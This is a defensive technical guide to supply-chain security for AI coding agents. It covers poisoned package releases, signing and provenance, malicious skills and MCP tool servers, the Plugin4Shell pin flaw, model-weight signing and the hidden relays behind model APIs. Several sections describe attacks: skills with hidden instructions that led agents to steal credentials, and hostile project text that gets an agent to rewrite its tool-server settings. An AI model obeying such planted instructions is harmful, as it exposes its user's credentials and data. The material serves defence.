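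If Microsoft's genuine releases had included build provenance, a malicious upload from outside the build system would have lacked it, and an installer that required it would have rejected both versions. A lock file made before that evening would also have prevented their installation.

Microsoft gave its own account on 25 November. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) writes that someone uploaded the versions "without authorization", that the malicious code was never in the repository, and that Microsoft's other packages for the toolkit were unaffected. He recommends staying on version 1.26.0 for now. He does not explain how the attacker was able to publish the versions.

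There are two unconfirmed explanations. StepSecurity reported that a newly created account had joined the project's maintainers on PyPI shortly before the uploads. The Register suggested that an intruder had taken over an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because trusted publishing could prevent the theft of a stored token, but an administrator who can change the project's workflows or its list of maintainers can get around it.

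### Malicious releases with valid records

LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many companies' models, suffered both kinds of attack in one year. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases made in the spring after a compromised security tool exposed an API token. An attacker with only a token has to upload from outside the project's build system, so the release lacks provenance, and a user who expects provenance can notice that.

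The attack of 21 October 2026 left no such gap, because LiteLLM's own release pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0. The cause was a mistake in May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an attacker used the key to get into that tool, and the break-in led to the theft of three GitHub tokens (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*).

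With this access the attacker pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository. The pipeline then built, signed and published its contents, according to a summary of LiteLLM's account in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026). The Python package was available for an hour and 44 minutes, and harmful container images stayed up for almost another hour, based on the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Not all of those will have been separate users, but this attack was clearly much larger than the ones on Cursor's marketplace and Microsoft's toolkit.

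A signature from LiteLLM's pipeline was technically genuine, so a user who checked only that the pipeline had made the file would have accepted it. Provenance usually identifies the repository that holds the workflow, but the workflow's steps can fetch code from anywhere.

The same problem has appeared on npm. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* (August 2026) describes a code-generating package whose malicious release had valid npm provenance. The release stole cloud credentials and used stolen publishing rights to publish itself in other packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. A rule that accepts any package with valid provenance would not stop such a worm.

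A flaw in npm's trusted publishing weakened the link between a package and its repository. Bloom Security found that npm identified the trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub also assigns. When an owner renames or deletes something on GitHub, someone else can take the old name, and that person could have inherited the right to publish the package without stealing any credentials. Adebayo reports that Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

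Before the fix, provenance from a repository under a new owner could have shown exactly the name a careful user expected. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows also contain permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. Software that compares these numbers between releases can detect a change of owner even when the name stays the same, though a person reading the page is unlikely to notice it.

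Reproducible builds can catch some of what provenance misses. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same steps from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so an independent party can rebuild the release and compare hashes. In a case like LiteLLM's, a rebuild from the real repository would not have matched the published package. The method doesn't help if the malicious code is in the real source, and it works only if the publisher releases the source and removes variations such as timestamps from the build.

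### Signature algorithms and the December 2026 announcements

All these checks depend on a private key being hard to work out from its public key. Sigstore normally signs with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, using the P-256 curve and the SHA-256 hash function. npm's registry signatures use the same combination. Apple's certificates for Mac developers use 2048-bit RSA keys, and RSA certificates for signing Windows programs need keys of at least 3072 bits.

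An RSA public key contains a number *n* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who finds the primes *p* and *q* can compute the private key. In ECDSA, the public key is a point *Q* = *dG* on an elliptic curve, where *G* is a fixed public point and *d* is the private key. Nobody has published a practical way to recover *d* from *Q* on the P-256 curve with an ordinary computer. Anyone who could do so could sign as the publisher.

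On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and consider the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

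The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that anyone can forge a Sigstore or npm signature today. It doesn't rule out a weakness in ECDSA either, since the only specific algorithm it offers reassurance about is RSA-2048. A developer who stopped checking signatures because of the news would be much worse off, because every attacker in this section got in with stolen credentials or by similar means, without breaking the cryptography.

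If ECDSA turned out to be weak, Sigstore's short-lived keys would limit some of the damage. If an attacker needed a week to recover a signing key, its certificate would have expired by then, and any new signature would get a timestamp outside the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The certificate authority, the log, the time server and the registry have keys that last for years, which would be better targets. Someone who recovered Fulcio's key could issue certificates in any publisher's name.

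Pinned hashes would probably still be secure, because they depend on SHA-256 and involve no private key. SLH-DSA, one of the US post-quantum signature standards, can also be built on SHA-256, so if the companies are right that those standards are unaffected, a lock file made from a good copy should remain reliable.

The eventual remedy is to replace the signature algorithms, most likely with SLH-DSA or ML-DSA, a standard based on mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic published separate results on lattices on 30 November, including a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-DSA, and advised continuing the move to post-quantum methods. Registries, Sigstore and operating system makers have to do most of that work. The developer's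 part is to keep her verification tools up to date, because an old tool can't check a signature made with a new algorithm.

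## Checking plugins, skills and tool servers

A genuine copy of Claude Code runs whatever add-ons the developer gives it. Anthropic's signature on the agent doesn't cover her code-review plugin or her bug-tracker server, so she has to check them separately.

According to The Hacker News (2026), a skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task and follows with roughly the authority of a user's prompt. Anthropic introduced the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. The security company HiddenLayer notes that OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot soon adopted it.

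Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines how a harness gets a server's list of tools and calls them.

A plugin is a package that can hold both skills and tool servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common format that GitHub published in August with Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. An author can now write a plugin once for several agents, so a bad release can reach the users of all of them.

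### Inherited permissions

Plugins inherit the agent's access to data and systems by default, according to *Plugin4Shell*, a report the security company AIR published in September 2026.

Hooks and local tool servers inherit the access because they are ordinary programs running under the user's account. With a skill, the model reads the text and issues the commands itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. A scanner that looks only for harmful code may miss such a skill, because the harmful part can be a sentence in English.

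Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary a lot. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent, and its reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of them (1.9%). Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Snyk and Bitdefender used different samples and probably different criteria, so neither figure gives a reliable rate for skills in general.

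### Why one review is not enough

An add-on's author can publish a new version at any time. On one skills marketplace, updates arrive with no changelog or list of changed lines, according to AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), a summary of research by Orca Security. Orca built skills that passed the marketplace's security audits, then made one malicious through a later update.

If a skill tells the agent to read a web page, the skill's author can change what the agent reads without releasing a new version. The author can rewrite the page after a scanner has approved the skill, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains. AIR tested this weakness with a skill that collected only users' email addresses. Every scanner AIR tried marked it safe, and AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. AIR's later report describes this as having "seized control"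 of the agents, which overstates what the experiment did, although a real attacker could have gone further.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. The tool server `postmark-mcp`, which someone uploaded to npm in September 2025, let an agent send email through Postmark. It worked as described until version 1.0.16, which began sending a hidden copy of each message to an outside address.

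Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the 15 clean versions covered only about two days. A high version number doesn't prove a long history, so the developer should also check the release dates.

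Koi discovered the change. A public record of it, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

Paubox, an email security company, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. BeyondMachines reports over 1,500 downloads a week. Both figures can be right if most of the downloads fell within one week, but someone who saw only the weekly figure would infer a much larger and steadier audience. As with `crossenv`, mirrors will have made some of the downloads, so the attacker probably copied mail from well under 1,643 people.

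Two checks would have exposed the package. Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm, so a user who started from Postmark's documentation would not have found one. A user who had version 1.0.15 could have compared it with 1.0.16 and seen the new recipient. Build provenance would not have helped, because the author built exactly what they meant to publish.

The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its author, but The Stack noted that people who had installed it still needed to remove it themselves.

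### Skills that changed hands

An attacker who takes over an existing skill also gets its users. AIR reports that 925 skills were hijacked from their maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. In each case the hijacker took over the repository behind the skill, so the marketplace kept sending users there. A hijacker can do this by claiming an abandoned GitHub name, a weakness that also affected npm's trusted publishing.

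AIR doesn't explain how it counted the agents. The figure might refer to installations, machines or something else, and an "affected" agent may not have run anything harmful. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, so it benefits if companies find these numbers alarming. The skill count is probably more reliable than the agent count, since anyone can list skills and look up their repositories, but nobody outside AIR appears to have redone it.

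### Cloned skills that later turned malicious

Another attacker built an audience with copies. The events come from Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by a company that sells security for AI agents:

- On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied the source repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a lookalike name.
- By 5 July the copied skills had their first installations on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The skill files were still identical to the real ones.
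- On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The leading skill was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills that day.
- On 2 August Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The malicious versions were therefore available for about three weeks. The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July, and other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This suggests PyPI had much better monitoring than the skills registry, though two packages are a small sample. The skills were also harder to judge, because their main files described ordinary tasks and the harmful instructions were in a second document that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip.

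Zenity reached its headline figure of 1.7 million installs by adding up the counters that skills.sh displayed for each skill in the family, and it warns that these do not count unique users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so most people or machines had probably installed the whole set at once. By early August individual skills had counters near 300,000. That is a better starting point than 1.7 million for estimating the number of users, though repeated or automated installs would lower the estimate further. Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials.

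The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity's report also promotes the company's own tool for testing skills. Still, Vercel and Microsoft acted on the findings, so there is little doubt that the campaign was real. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later use.

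### Commit pins

The usual defence against an add-on that changes is to pin it to one version. Most add-ons are stored in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their source code. Git saves each version of a project as a commit, identified by a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits computed from the files and the history before them.

A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue that tells the harness where to fetch each plugin. An invented entry with a pin might contain:

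```
plugin      example-review
repository  github.com/example/review
version     2.3.0
commit      41d7...  (40 digits in full)
```

Only the commit specifies the exact contents. The repository's owner can later attach the label "2.3.0" to different code, and a branch, which is a named series of commits, changes with every new commit. If someone reviews commit 41d7... and the harness installs exactly that commit, someone who later hijacks the repository can't change what the user gets.

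Git normally computes these hashes with SHA-1, an older function. Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017, but Git now detects the known method of making them, so this is a smaller worry than the ones below.

A pin covers only the files in the repository. The pinned code can still download other packages when it starts, read a web page that changes, or connect to a tool server on someone else's machine. A pin also keeps out security fixes until someone updates the pin.

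### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects the user only if the harness enforces it. On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had installed that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force.

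Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the attacker could be a dishonest author, someone with a maintainer's stolen account, or the new owner of a repository that had changed hands. Pins were meant to protect users against these people. Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) adds that the user did not have to click anything if automatic updates were on.

To fix this, the harness has to check which commit is in the folder after fetching the plugin, and stop if it differs from the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line change. A marketplace can't make the change for the user, because it is the harness that uses the pin to fetch the files.

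Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | State of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in the changelog |
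| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and has moved consumers to Antigravity CLI |

GitHub may have fixed Copilot since then without announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Until there is evidence of a fix, Copilot users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub, because AIR says GitHub blocks the technique that works against Copilot. This does not help with Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

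The developer in the example is probably safe already. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* shows that the agent had reached version 2.1.277 by 18 September. She can check which version her terminal uses by running `claude --version`, and find the extension's version in her editor's list of extensions.

The Hacker News, cited by Digital Matters, reported that as of 18 September Plugin4Shell had no CVE number, the identifier that most software uses to look up known flaws, and that none of the four makers had published an advisory. An automatic inventory that matches installed versions against CVE entries would therefore have missed the flaw.

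### What the MCP registry checks

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, instead addresses who is entitled to use a server's name. It is a catalogue backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP, and it stores descriptions of servers but not their code.

A publisher has to log in before adding a server, and the form of login determines the name. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives two patterns:

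- Someone who logs in through GitHub gets a name that begins with their account, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`.
- Someone who proves control of a domain gets a name that begins with the domain in reverse, so the owner of example.com can publish `com.example/server`.

The publisher proves control of a domain by adding a DNS record or placing a file on the domain's website. According to its description on pkg.go.dev, the registry also allows logins from GitHub Actions, so an automated build can publish.

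Further checks cover the package or server that an entry points to. According to a copy of the official requirements hosted by Glama (2026), the publisher must control any package that the entry names, and the package must come from a trusted public registry. StackOne, which sells connections between software services, explains in a guide for publishers that a remote server with a domain name must have an address on that domain or a subdomain of it.

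These rules would have made the postmark-mcp fraud harder but not impossible. The impostor could not have registered a name based on Postmark's domain, but could have registered one like `io.github.someone/postmark-mcp`. A developer who looked only at the part after the slash would have seen the same name as on npm. Developers should first compare the part before the slash with the company's real domain or GitHub account.

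The name check has the same gaps as other checks on accounts and domains. Someone who takes over an account or domain can pass it, and so can the owner of a misspelled domain. A verified publisher can still write harmful code. A remote server can also change without a new entry in the registry.

Many users will also never see the official registry, because its documentation directs harnesses to other marketplaces that copy its data. These users depend on their marketplace to copy names correctly and remove bad entries promptly.

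### Settings and instruction files

A settings file can undermine checks on the add-ons by adding a new tool server or hook, or by sending the agent's requests to another endpoint. Anthropic has fixed the flaw that let a project's settings redirect requests before the user trusted the project, but the settings can still redirect them afterward.

In the example setup these files matter most:

| File | What a change to it can do |
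|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Change the endpoint, hooks and permissions for everyone who uses the project |
| `.claude/settings.json` in the user's home folder | Do the same for one user in all projects |
| `.mcp.json` in the project | Add or replace tool servers |
| The editor's own `settings.json` | Change the endpoint and credential that the extension uses |
| `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | Give the model standing instructions |

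An instruction file is only text and can't set an endpoint by itself, but an agent may follow an instruction in it to edit a settings file if its permissions allow. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes how hostile text in a project can get a coding agent to rewrite its list of tool servers without any dialog. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to treat this as a flaw in their tools because changing the file "requires explicit user permission".

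Someone who approves changes to her code is unlikely to realise that she is also approving new programs and new destinations for her data, though the companies have a point that permission to edit any file technically covers this edit too. It is safer to treat settings files as code that will run and to exclude them from any general permission to edit.

An update to the harness can also change how an old file affects the agent. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code has read `AGENTS.md` in projects that have no `CLAUDE.md`, so it may now follow instructions that a colleague wrote for another agent.

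The developer can review these files by listing every web address in them and accounting for each one. She should look especially for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which changes where Claude Code sends its requests, and compare its value with the address that `/status` displays. For files in a shared project, `git log -p <file>` shows each past change and the name recorded for its author. Files in her home folder usually have no such history, so she needs to keep a copy or a hash of the approved version.

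Locking works best when the agent lacks the rights to undo it. If she only marks a file as read-only, an agent running under her account can remove the mark. Stronger options are:

- In a shared repository, the team can require a named person to approve any change to the files in the table. This protects the shared copy but not edits on one machine.
- An organisation can fix the endpoint in its managed settings. If only an administrator can write to that file, an agent without administrator rights can't change it.
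- For Copilot, administrators can now require that skills, hooks, tool servers and extensions arrive only through plugins, as KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported in November 2026. This leaves one channel to review. It also makes the missing fix for Plugin4Shell more important, because everything then depends on the plugins being the reviewed ones.

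### A procedure for each add-on

1. **Choose.** Start from the documentation of the service that the add-on connects to, and follow its link. If the service does not mention the add-on, assume that an outsider made it. A skill that only contains a page of instructions may be quicker to write than to check.

2. **Review.** Download a copy without installing it and read every file, including secondary documents that the main file only refers to. List the commands it runs, the packages it installs, the addresses it contacts and the credentials it needs. A clean scanner result is useful, but it can't replace this step, as AIR's and Orca's tests showed.

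3. **Pin.** Record the full commit hash of the reviewed copy, or the exact version and file hash for a package from npm or PyPI. Turn off automatic updates for that add-on. The settings for a tool server often name a package without a version, which lets the launcher fetch a newer one, so add the version number there too.

4. **Confirm the installed hash.** In the reviewed copy, `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the commit that is really there, and it should equal the pin. Then compare this copy with the folder that the harness installed, for example with `diff -r --exclude=.git`. Any difference needs an explanation, although some harnesses add small files of their own. This comparison would have revealed a plugin swapped through Plugin4Shell, whichever agent installed it.

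5. **Review again at each change.** Before moving a pin, run `git diff` with the old and new hashes and read what changed. For a package, compare the contents of the two versions. Check again who owns the repository. A remote tool server offers no file to compare, so save its tool descriptions and look for differences when it next connects. The supplier can still change the code behind identical descriptions, so give such a server only the data and credentials that the supplier could safely hold.

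## Checking model weights that you host yourself

A user can directly examine the model behind her agent only if she has its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a machine she controls.

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the developer in the example would need an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Suppose she stops using the relay and runs one of IBM's Granite models on her own server. She can check the model's files before starting it, but she also has to confirm that her agent sends its requests to that server. If a settings file still contains the relay's address, the requests will go to the relay instead of the model she verified.

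### Signing a folder of weights

A model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split into several files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can process. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, in which the publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. An invented example might contain:

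```
config.json                         SHA-256 5be1...
tokenizer.json                      SHA-256 c07a...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    SHA-256 83d4...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    SHA-256 1f96...
signature over the whole list
```

The list and signature go in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, a certificate or Sigstore's short-lived keys.

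The user's tool first verifies the signature on the list. It then computes the hash of each file on her disk and compares it with the listed one. Changing a single weight changes that file's hash, and changing the list to match makes the signature invalid. For a model signed with Sigstore, the command is:

```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER --signature model.sig \
  --identity IDENTITY --identity_provider PROVIDER
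```

To verify a model's signature, the user has to state whose signature she expects and which login service confirms that identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that these settings have no sensible default. She should take them from the publisher's documentation, as with signed programs.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends checking the files right after the download and ideally again just before loading them into memory, since they may have changed in between. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), publishers of very large models can list hashes for portions of a file, which lets the user's computer check several at once.

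A valid signature shows who released the weights, but not that their training was sound. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. If someone slipped harmful examples into the training data, the publisher could sign the resulting model in good faith and every check would pass. Nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by reading a model's billions of weights the way a reviewer reads a program's source code.

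An insider could also alter the weights after training but before the publisher signs them. Signing the weights when training ends and again at publication makes such a change detectable. CoSAI would also like publishers to sign statements about a model's training data or test scores. Users would still have to trust that these statements are true, but the publisher couldn't later deny making them.

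### Publishers and hubs that sign

NVIDIA and IBM are the clearest examples of publishers that sign their weights in 2026. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog. These models carry a "Signed" badge.

The badge also appears on NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Users verify the copy with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released it, but they have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the catalogue's servers, where an intruder could replace both it and the model, so a certificate kept from an earlier download is useful for comparison.

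IBM began signing its models with Granite 4.0, whose weights it publishes on Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. By 29 April 2026 it was signing its released language, vision, speech, embedding and guardian models, according to IBM's *Granite*. That list does not include the time-series models described on the same page. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls signing experimental and warns of breaking changes. It also tells users to make sure they have downloaded all the weight files and have not added, removed or modified any. An incomplete download can therefore cause a check to fail, so a failed check doesn't prove tampering.

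Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, distributes a Granite model as a signed container image, which users can check with `cosign`.

Kaggle, Google's hub for data science, has tried signing models automatically when someone uploads them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as an experiment, so a given Kaggle model may not have a signature. The hub signs with the identity of the uploader's account, which helps users tell Meta's real account from an imitation. But someone who takes over the real account can also get its signature. CoSAI argues that signing eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, which is true if the publisher signs before uploading, but not if the hub confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature itself.

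### Reused account names on model hubs

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, such as `ExampleLab/translator`. If the owner deletes the ExampleLab account, anyone can register that account name again and upload a different model as `ExampleLab/translator`. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a Unit 42 report, showed that this weakness also affected the model catalogues of large cloud companies.

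If the owner deletes the account with the model still in it, downloads fail until someone takes the name, and users may notice. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads continue to work. A stranger who then registers the old name can break the redirect and supply a different model without interrupting downloads.

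The researchers tested this on two services:

- **Google Vertex AI.** They found models that Google listed as verified although the authors' accounts no longer existed. Google's green check mark means only that the model can run on the service. They registered one of the names and uploaded their own model, which Vertex AI then deployed in place of the original. This gave them access to the environment running it, a container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.
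- **Microsoft Azure AI Foundry.** The same method worked and gave them the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model.

The researchers also found vulnerable models on Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. They removed their test code afterwards and did not report any criminal use of the method.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. If someone re-registers a deleted account's name between two scans, the model might still get through, because the account would exist again. Saraf and Balassiano mention no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

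A user's best defence is to pin the model to a specific commit, as with add-ons. Hugging Face's software accepts the full commit hash as the `revision` setting. This pins the weights too, because Git tracks each large file through a small pointer file that contains its SHA-256 hash. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a private copy of important models after scanning and verifying them. A publisher's signature would also reveal a swapped model, but only if the user's software refuses unsigned models.

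The file format affects how much damage a malicious model can do. Pickle, an older Python format, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Safetensors stores only the weights and a short description of them, so loading it runs no code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Safetensors became Hugging Face's default in 2023. Some repositories also include Python scripts, which the developer should read before letting the loading program run them.

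### Converted and compressed copies

Many people who run a model at home don't use the publisher's files. They download a smaller copy that someone has compressed by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block and replaces every weight with one of 16 whole numbers. With a scale of 0.05, three weights would change like this:

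| Original weight | Stored number | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.112 | 2 | 0.10 |
| −0.238 | −5 | −0.25 |
| 0.049 | 1 | 0.05 |

A compressed copy of the model weights contains different bytes from the original, so its hash won't match and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. Converting the file for another program also changes the hash, even if the conversion only rearranges the numbers. Because compression rounds the weights, the user can't recover the original file from the compressed one.

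She therefore has to trust whoever made the copy. CoSAI says whoever converts a model should sign the result as a new model, but that signature identifies the converter, not the original publisher. To avoid relying on a stranger, she can use the original publisher's compressed copy, if there is one, or verify the original weights and compress them herself. If the converter names the exact tool version and settings, she may be able to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

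You can also compare the weights directly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples weights at the same positions in two models and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, which is strong evidence that the copy came from Mistral-7B.

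The score can't show that the converter did nothing else. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned (further trained) version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. So retraining changed those weights less than ordinary compression changed Mistral's. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their tool can't distinguish light fine-tuning from compression to 4 bits or fewer. A converter who slightly retrained a model to add a harmful behaviour could probably hide the change among the rounding errors from compression.

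### Testing whether one model came from another

Fine-tuned models pose a similar problem, because their hashes also differ from the parent's and the record of their origin may be missing or false. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the parent model was listed for only 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Hugging Face doesn't verify these listings.

A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. A useful test has to include an estimate of how often unrelated models would score as high by chance.

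*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models are independent, meaning that their training began from separately drawn random weights. The test relies on the hidden units in each layer, which compute intermediate values. The order of these units is arbitrary, since rearranging them consistently doesn't change the model's answers. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, whereas similar units in two independent models would be in the same positions only by chance.

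For each layer, the main version of the test works as follows:

1. Take the weights that feed the *h* hidden units in each model.
2. Pair every unit in the first model with one in the second so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. Call the partner of unit *i* π(*i*).
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order:

```
r = 1 − 6 · Σ (π(i) − i)² / ( h · (h² − 1) )
```

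4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability that independent models would give a result at least this high.

*r* is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and near 0 if the pairing is random. The test then combines the p-values from all layers into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which form 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), over a third of the amount used for Llama 2. In four comparisons of Llama 2 with unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

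The user sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, the test wrongly flags about one unrelated pair in a thousand, provided that training treated all hidden units alike, as common methods do. The rate of missed relationships is less certain. The test missed none of the 69 related pairs, but they came from a few model families with one architecture, and nobody had tried to disguise the relationships.

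A thief can easily disguise a copied model by shuffling its hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of values inside each layer that a shuffle must rearrange in the same way. The test still detected related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be.

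Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is easier for an ordinary user to run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. In its main test, it found the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With only 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%.

A positive result doesn't show which model came first. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) correctly classified ten public models, but the paper notes that it establishes only shared ancestry, and that determining which model descends from the other requires other records. Release dates will often be enough.

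A negative result is harder to interpret. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a widely used measure of weight similarity almost completely fails after pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller). None of these tests can detect distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers, because it leaves no trace in the weights. If a model's page describes it as a fine-tuned Llama but the test finds no relationship, the label is probably false unless the model was pruned, so the developer should check for pruning first.

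## Finding out who answers behind a model API

A developer who uses a model through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests, cannot check the model's weights. She knows the address her harness sends requests to and sees the responses, but several companies may handle each request in between.

### The path of one request

Suppose she asks Claude Code to fix a bug while her settings still contain the relay's address.

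1. Claude Code assembles the prompt, parts of her files, the list of tools and the name of the model she chose, then sends all of it to the relay over an encrypted connection.
2. The relay decrypts the request. Xie and colleagues describe what normally follows: the relay checks the credential it sold her, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The operator can read everything at this point, edit it, or ask for a cheaper model.
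3. The request goes to the model's maker, to a cloud company or to another relay. A second relay has the same powers as the first, and the developer can't see that it exists.
4. The company that runs the model decrypts the request, applies its own safeguards and passes it to a model. It can also read the request, add instructions and choose a different model.
5. The answer travels back the same way. Each relay can change the text, the tool calls, the model name and the number of tokens she will pay for.

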